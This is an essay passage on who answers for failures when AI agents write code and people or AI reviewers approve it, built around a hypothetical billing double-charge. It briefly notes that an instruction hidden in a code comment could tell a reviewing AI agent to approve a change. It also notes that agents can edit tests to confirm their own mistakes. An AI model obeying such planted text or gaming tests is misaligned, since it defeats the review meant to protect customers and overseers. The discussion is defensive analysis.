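Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the common mistake of giving people and machines the tasks that suit each and expecting the best of both. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Code review can follow this pattern, with an agent writing quickly and a person supplying judgement. But the agent's speed also changes the person's job, so the combination has problems that neither had alone.

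Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a person might play in an automated system, and several could apply to an approver. She might correct the agent's mistakes, explain the decision afterwards, slow down releases or take responsibility if something fails. She might also be a "stand-in", whose presence suggests that the company has done something about the risk, whether or not it has. They suspect that many people in automated systems are there mainly as stand-ins.

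An approver needs different things for each of these roles. She can slow down releases if she is able to say no, but she needs time and access to the code to correct mistakes. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a person needs the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision in order to answer for it fairly. The approver of the billing change had judgement and some power, but she had too little time, and nobody had told her what the code did when the payment provider was slow.

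One of their cases shows what can happen when someone has power without information. In August 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS John McCain put an error-prone new navigation system into manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering without realising it. The display named the station in control, but in type so small that neither helmsman saw it was the wrong station. The ship hit another vessel and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

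Crootof and colleagues conclude that policymakers should regulate the whole system of person and machine instead of just placing a person in it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which looks at UK and EU law, argues that such systems often fail in ways the person can't control. It recommends that the law assign responsibility according to how each system uses its human, to avoid pointless scapegoating.

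A company could apply the same idea to code review in at least five ways, and it could combine them. Under the first four, the company would still refund the customers who paid twice, so the table's last column shows who pays for the arrangement itself.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Who answers for a failure | Who bears the added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on each approver's load | The approver | The approver for her reading, the manager for her load | The company, through more review hours or slower releases |
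| Evidence from the requester | The requester, then the approver | The requester for the evidence, the approver for accepting it | The requester's team, through time spent testing |
| One owner for each system | Whoever the owner chooses | The owner | The company, through the owner's budget |
| Tests and AI reviewers | Software, with people for risky changes | Whoever approves the tests and the rules | The company, through building and maintaining the checks |
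| Duties for vendors and platforms | The approver, with better information | The vendor for what its product decides | The vendor, and its customers through higher prices |

### Limits on what one person approves

The smallest change would keep individual ownership but give the approver only as much work as she can check. Cheong and colleagues recommend keeping an agent's pull requests small enough for one reviewer to read. They also suggest that teams list the kinds of decision an agent must not make alone, such as how long to keep users' data, and require a second reviewer when a change involves one. The description of each pull request should list every choice that the task left open. They derived this advice from philosophical arguments about AI agents and say nobody has tested it with software teams.

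A size limit alone wouldn't have helped the approver much, because the agent could have sent her the same 4,800 lines in smaller pieces. The company would also have to limit how many pull requests she receives, give her time to read them and protect her when she refuses one.

At the 400 lines an hour assumed earlier, 4,800 lines take twelve hours to check. The company would need four reviewers working three hours each, which at $100 an hour adds $900 a week. It could instead run fewer agents. Romanchuk and Bondar say that limiting agents' output to what people can verify preserves individual responsibility but gives up the advantage of scale. The company could keep some of that advantage by raising the limit as it added reviewers.

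With a limit of 400 lines, the billing change would have arrived as five pull requests, and the approver could have read all of them in a week and a half. On the invented figures used earlier, a full reading catches only 40% of failures, so she would probably still have missed the fault, but she would have had a good answer to anyone who called her careless. Splitting the change could also hide the fault. If the retry were in one pull request and the code that creates reference numbers in another, each might look correct, so somebody would have to read them together.

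The right to refuse is the hardest part to put into practice. *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (Osmani, 2026) describes how the maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request because nobody had the capacity to review it, not necessarily because the code was bad. At 400 lines an hour, reviewing it would have taken more than 32 hours, or nearly eleven weeks of the approver's review time.

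The company could give the approver, who has a quota, a similar right. If she refused a change because she lacked time to review it, the company would leave the refusal out of pay discussions and send the change back to her manager. He could then find another reviewer or approve it under his own name.

If the right to refuse exists only in the staff handbook, the approver is more likely to become a moral crumple zone than if the company had promised her nothing. After the double charge, her manager could point to the handbook and say that she was free to refuse.

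### Evidence from the requester

Osmani wants authors to do more before they request a review. Under his four-part "PR Contract", the author states what the change is for, gives proof that it works, rates its risk and identifies what AI wrote, and names one or two areas where a person's opinion would help. The proof can include test results, screenshots or logs of manual tests.

The requester would have had to mark the billing change as high risk because the code handles payments, and he could have pointed the approver to the retry logic. Collecting proof might also have led him to the fault, but only if he had tried a slow payment, since an accurate log of one ordinary payment would not have revealed it.

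Under this arrangement, the requester is responsible for whether the evidence is genuine and relevant, and the approver for whether it was enough. This seems fairer than the slogan's division, because the requester can run the code before anyone else is waiting for it.

Osmani argues that an author who can't fill in the contract doesn't understand the change well enough to ask anyone to approve it. But a completed contract doesn't show that the author understands the change, because an agent can write all four parts. The approver would then have one more plausible document to check. It would help to ask for evidence the approver can reproduce, such as a command that simulates a slow payment and prints the number of charges. She could run it in a minute, and it would be much harder to fake than a paragraph.

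He also says that the most successful teams have converged on this framework, which is sensible advice from a practitioner. But he doesn't compare teams that use it with teams that don't, or measure how many faults it prevents.

The requester could also become the new crumple zone. If the manager expects him to submit twenty agent-written changes a week, he faces the same problem as the approver, one step earlier. And if the company treats the contract as a form to complete, saying that the evidence was attached can become as empty an answer as saying that the checks passed.

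### One owner for the billing service

Romanchuk and Bondar's second option is for the company to make a person or group responsible for the results of a batch of changes or a whole system, rather than for each approval. They say this would make responsibility personal again, but would require the company to create new roles and accept some risk across all the changes together. They offer no data to support this proposal or their model.

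If the subscription company had put one engineer in charge of the billing service, that owner could have commissioned the test for duplicate payments, which in the earlier calculation looked much cheaper than reading the code, or released the change to a few customers first. The approver would still have answered for the parts she agreed to read, but the owner would have had to explain why no other safeguard protected customers from a faulty retry.

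An owner can also install protections that don't depend on anyone finding the fault. Romanchuk and Bondar point to high-frequency trading, where computers traded faster than people could supervise them. After failures, regulators introduced circuit breakers and other system-wide controls. A circuit breaker for billing might stop all payments once ten customers have paid twice within an hour, so that the company owes ten refunds instead of thousands.

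But if the owner is a group, nobody may answer for the software. If "the billing team owns it", each engineer can assume that someone else has thought about slow payments, and a customer's complaint reaches no one in particular. That would be an accountability sink under either of Davies's definitions. Naming one person as the owner avoids this, provided that complaints and incident reports reach that person.

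A named service owner without authority could be blamed unfairly for even more than an approver, because she would answer for every change to the service. For the role to be fair, the company would have to let her stop a release, assign hours to testing and decide which tasks agents may do. If she asks for 30 hours to build a payment test and her manager refuses, he should record that he accepted the risk.

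Accepting risk across many changes also requires the company to decide which failures it can tolerate. An owner judged only on the number of failures has little reason to prioritize the payment code.

### Tests and AI reviewers instead of human readers

Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* that people should no longer do most of the reading in code review. He claims that agents can serve every purpose of review, from finding defects to keeping a team informed, more cheaply than people can. He also argues that making people review agents' code creates a bottleneck and gives false assurance, because hurried reviewers approve whatever looks right. For most routine changes, he thinks requiring a person to read the code is no longer worthwhile.

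The second claim fits much of the evidence on reviewers' capacity, but the first is less well supported. Monperrus cites the benchmark SWE-bench, on which the best agents resolve more than 80% of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. Those problems have already been described, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has reported. He presents no new experiment, and he lists a direct comparison of agents and human reviewers on known faults as future work.

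Monperrus recognises that an agent may miss a fault without any sign of doubt, and he recommends using several agents that must all agree before a change merges. This helps less if the agents make the same mistakes. If three agents each miss 30% of faults, 2.7% of faults get past all three when the misses are independent, and 30% do when the agents all miss the same ones. Requiring agreement also blocks more good changes. If each agent wrongly objects to 10% of them, independently of the others, together they block about 27%. He says researchers need to measure how far agents' failures overlap.

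Someone could also hide an instruction in a code comment telling the reviewing agent to approve. Human reviewers don't have this weakness, and he accepts that nobody has fully solved it.

Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, so the billing change would presumably still go to the approver. If the other eleven pull requests were routine, agents would handle them and she would have all three hours for the billing change. She could then check 1,200 of its 1,800 lines instead of 450, without any extra reviewers.

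Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming book *Clean Code*, went further. According to Seemann, Martin wrote in July 2026 that he read none of his agents' code and instead surrounded the agents with "extreme constraints". These included mutation testing, in which a tool deliberately breaks the code to check whether the tests fail. In the billing service, this might have revealed that no test covered the retry code, because every test would still have passed after the tool altered it.

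Martin said he had very high confidence in the results, but his confidence isn't a measurement. Seemann notes that Martin has since backed away from using this set-up, though that doesn't show that the approach fails. Seemann sees no inherent barrier to developing software without people reading the code, since human reading was never foolproof and the replacement only has to do better.

The software consultancy Thoughtworks collects similar experiences from practitioners who review specifications and tests before an agent writes the code. It suggests reading 200 lines of tests that define the program's intended behavior, rather than 10,000 lines of generated code. At the approver's speed, that would take half an hour instead of 25 hours. If a person writes the tests first, the agent also can't write a test that merely confirms its own mistake. But one practitioner said they would rather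 review code than specifications, because code at least reflects what the system does. And if a specification doesn't mention slow payments, reviewing it helps no more than reading a diff without thinking of them.

All these checks can pass and customers can still pay twice, which leaves open who is responsible. Monperrus argues that companies already let automated tests block or permit a release without naming a person for every verdict, and that they can govern agents the same way. He is right about individual verdicts, but someone at the company must still answer for the rules, including which changes count as routine and which tests must pass. Cheong and colleagues suggest a named human owner for test files, since agents can edit those too. Without such people, a company could excuse a failure by saying that the agents agreed, which would create another accountability sink.

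The person who approves high-risk changes would become the new crumple zone. Monperrus wants a named human to be legally accountable for regulated code. If that person sees only the agents' summary, they take responsibility for the most dangerous changes with little information about them.

Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, propose a compromise in which agents help at every stage, from preparing a pull request to learning from it afterwards, while people keep control of the main decisions. This proposal is also untested. They cite a finding that reviewers with AI help reported a larger number of minor issues but not of serious defects, which suggests that giving the approver an agent might not have helped her find the double charge.

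At the company described earlier, the revert rate stayed roughly flat while AI approved some of the changes. This is the closest thing to a test of agent review, but the company chose which changes skipped human review, so the result doesn't show what would happen if agents reviewed everything.

### Clearer terms and better records

The first four arrangements leave the vendor's position unchanged. Farrag and Saber want vendors' terms to list each mode in which a product approves code or acts without confirmation, and to state the customer's duty in that mode. They want platforms' logs to separate approvals from comments, and to show whether an agent wrote a change, who approved it and whether the author and approver were the same party. They also want a record that the party responsible under the terms formed a judgement before the merge.

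This could have helped the inquiry by showing which revision the approver accepted and any earlier comments on it from an AI reviewer, but it would not have exposed the faulty retry. Farrag and Saber do not claim that today's gaps have harmed anyone, and they found no dispute that depended on a missing record.

They also report the objection that reading a diff leaves no natural trace, so a compulsory record of it would show compliance instead of judgement. They answer that their finding holds even if this is true, because an approval still doesn't show that anybody read the change. They are right about the finding, but whether a new record would be useful does depend on the objection. If GitHub added a box marked "I have verified this change", hurried reviewers would tick it whether or not they had read the change, and their employer would have a signed statement to use against them.

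A short note of what the approver tried, such as "I tried a declined card but not a slow payment", would give more information than a ticked box. She could still have copied the note from an agent, so a company that relies on such notes should occasionally ask approvers to demonstrate what they tried.

Contract terms that only described the customer's duty more clearly would also do little for the approver. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from the people who use or supervise an AI system to the people who make it. It argues that contractual limits on liability distance AI companies from the harm their products cause. A vendor that had to pay part of the refunds would have a reason to find out how often its agent writes faulty retries.

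But the vendor would raise its prices to cover the risk, and if it paid for the whole loss, the subscription company would have less reason to test. Splitting the loss would give both of them a reason to be careful. A more modest duty would be for the vendor to publish its agent's most common faults. If the approver had known that retries were a common problem, she would have had a good idea where to spend her 67 minutes.

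Sharing responsibility with the vendor could also create a new accountability sink. The vendor could blame the employer's instructions while the employer blamed the agent, and neither might change anything until the dispute was over. Meanwhile, the employer would have to refund its own customers and argue with the vendor later.

### Testing the oversight first

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee algorithms, such as the risk scores judges use. He found that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because they let agencies adopt poor algorithms and leave the operators to take responsibility for the harm.

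Crootof and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. A later audit found an error rate of 93%. Among the accusations that a person had reviewed, 44% were wrong. Reviewers seem to have helped a great deal, but they still let through many false accusations. This wasn't a controlled trial, though, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the others.

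Green proposes that a government agency should justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency couldn't use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Government decisions can take away people's freedom or income, and most code carries less risk, so public approval would usually be excessive for it. But a company could still require the written justification and have someone outside the team that wants the agent examine the evidence.

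The subscription company could collect that evidence by planting known faults in pull requests, with the reviewers' agreement, and removing any they missed before the merge. Monperrus suggests measuring AI reviewers in the same way, and also measuring the share of defects that reach customers despite an agent's approval. If the approver found four of twenty planted faults when she had twelve pull requests to review in a week, and eleven of twenty when she had three, the company would have good reason to think her workload was much of the problem. The company should keep her score out of her performance review, or she will have a reason to read more carefully during the test than she has time to in an ordinary week.
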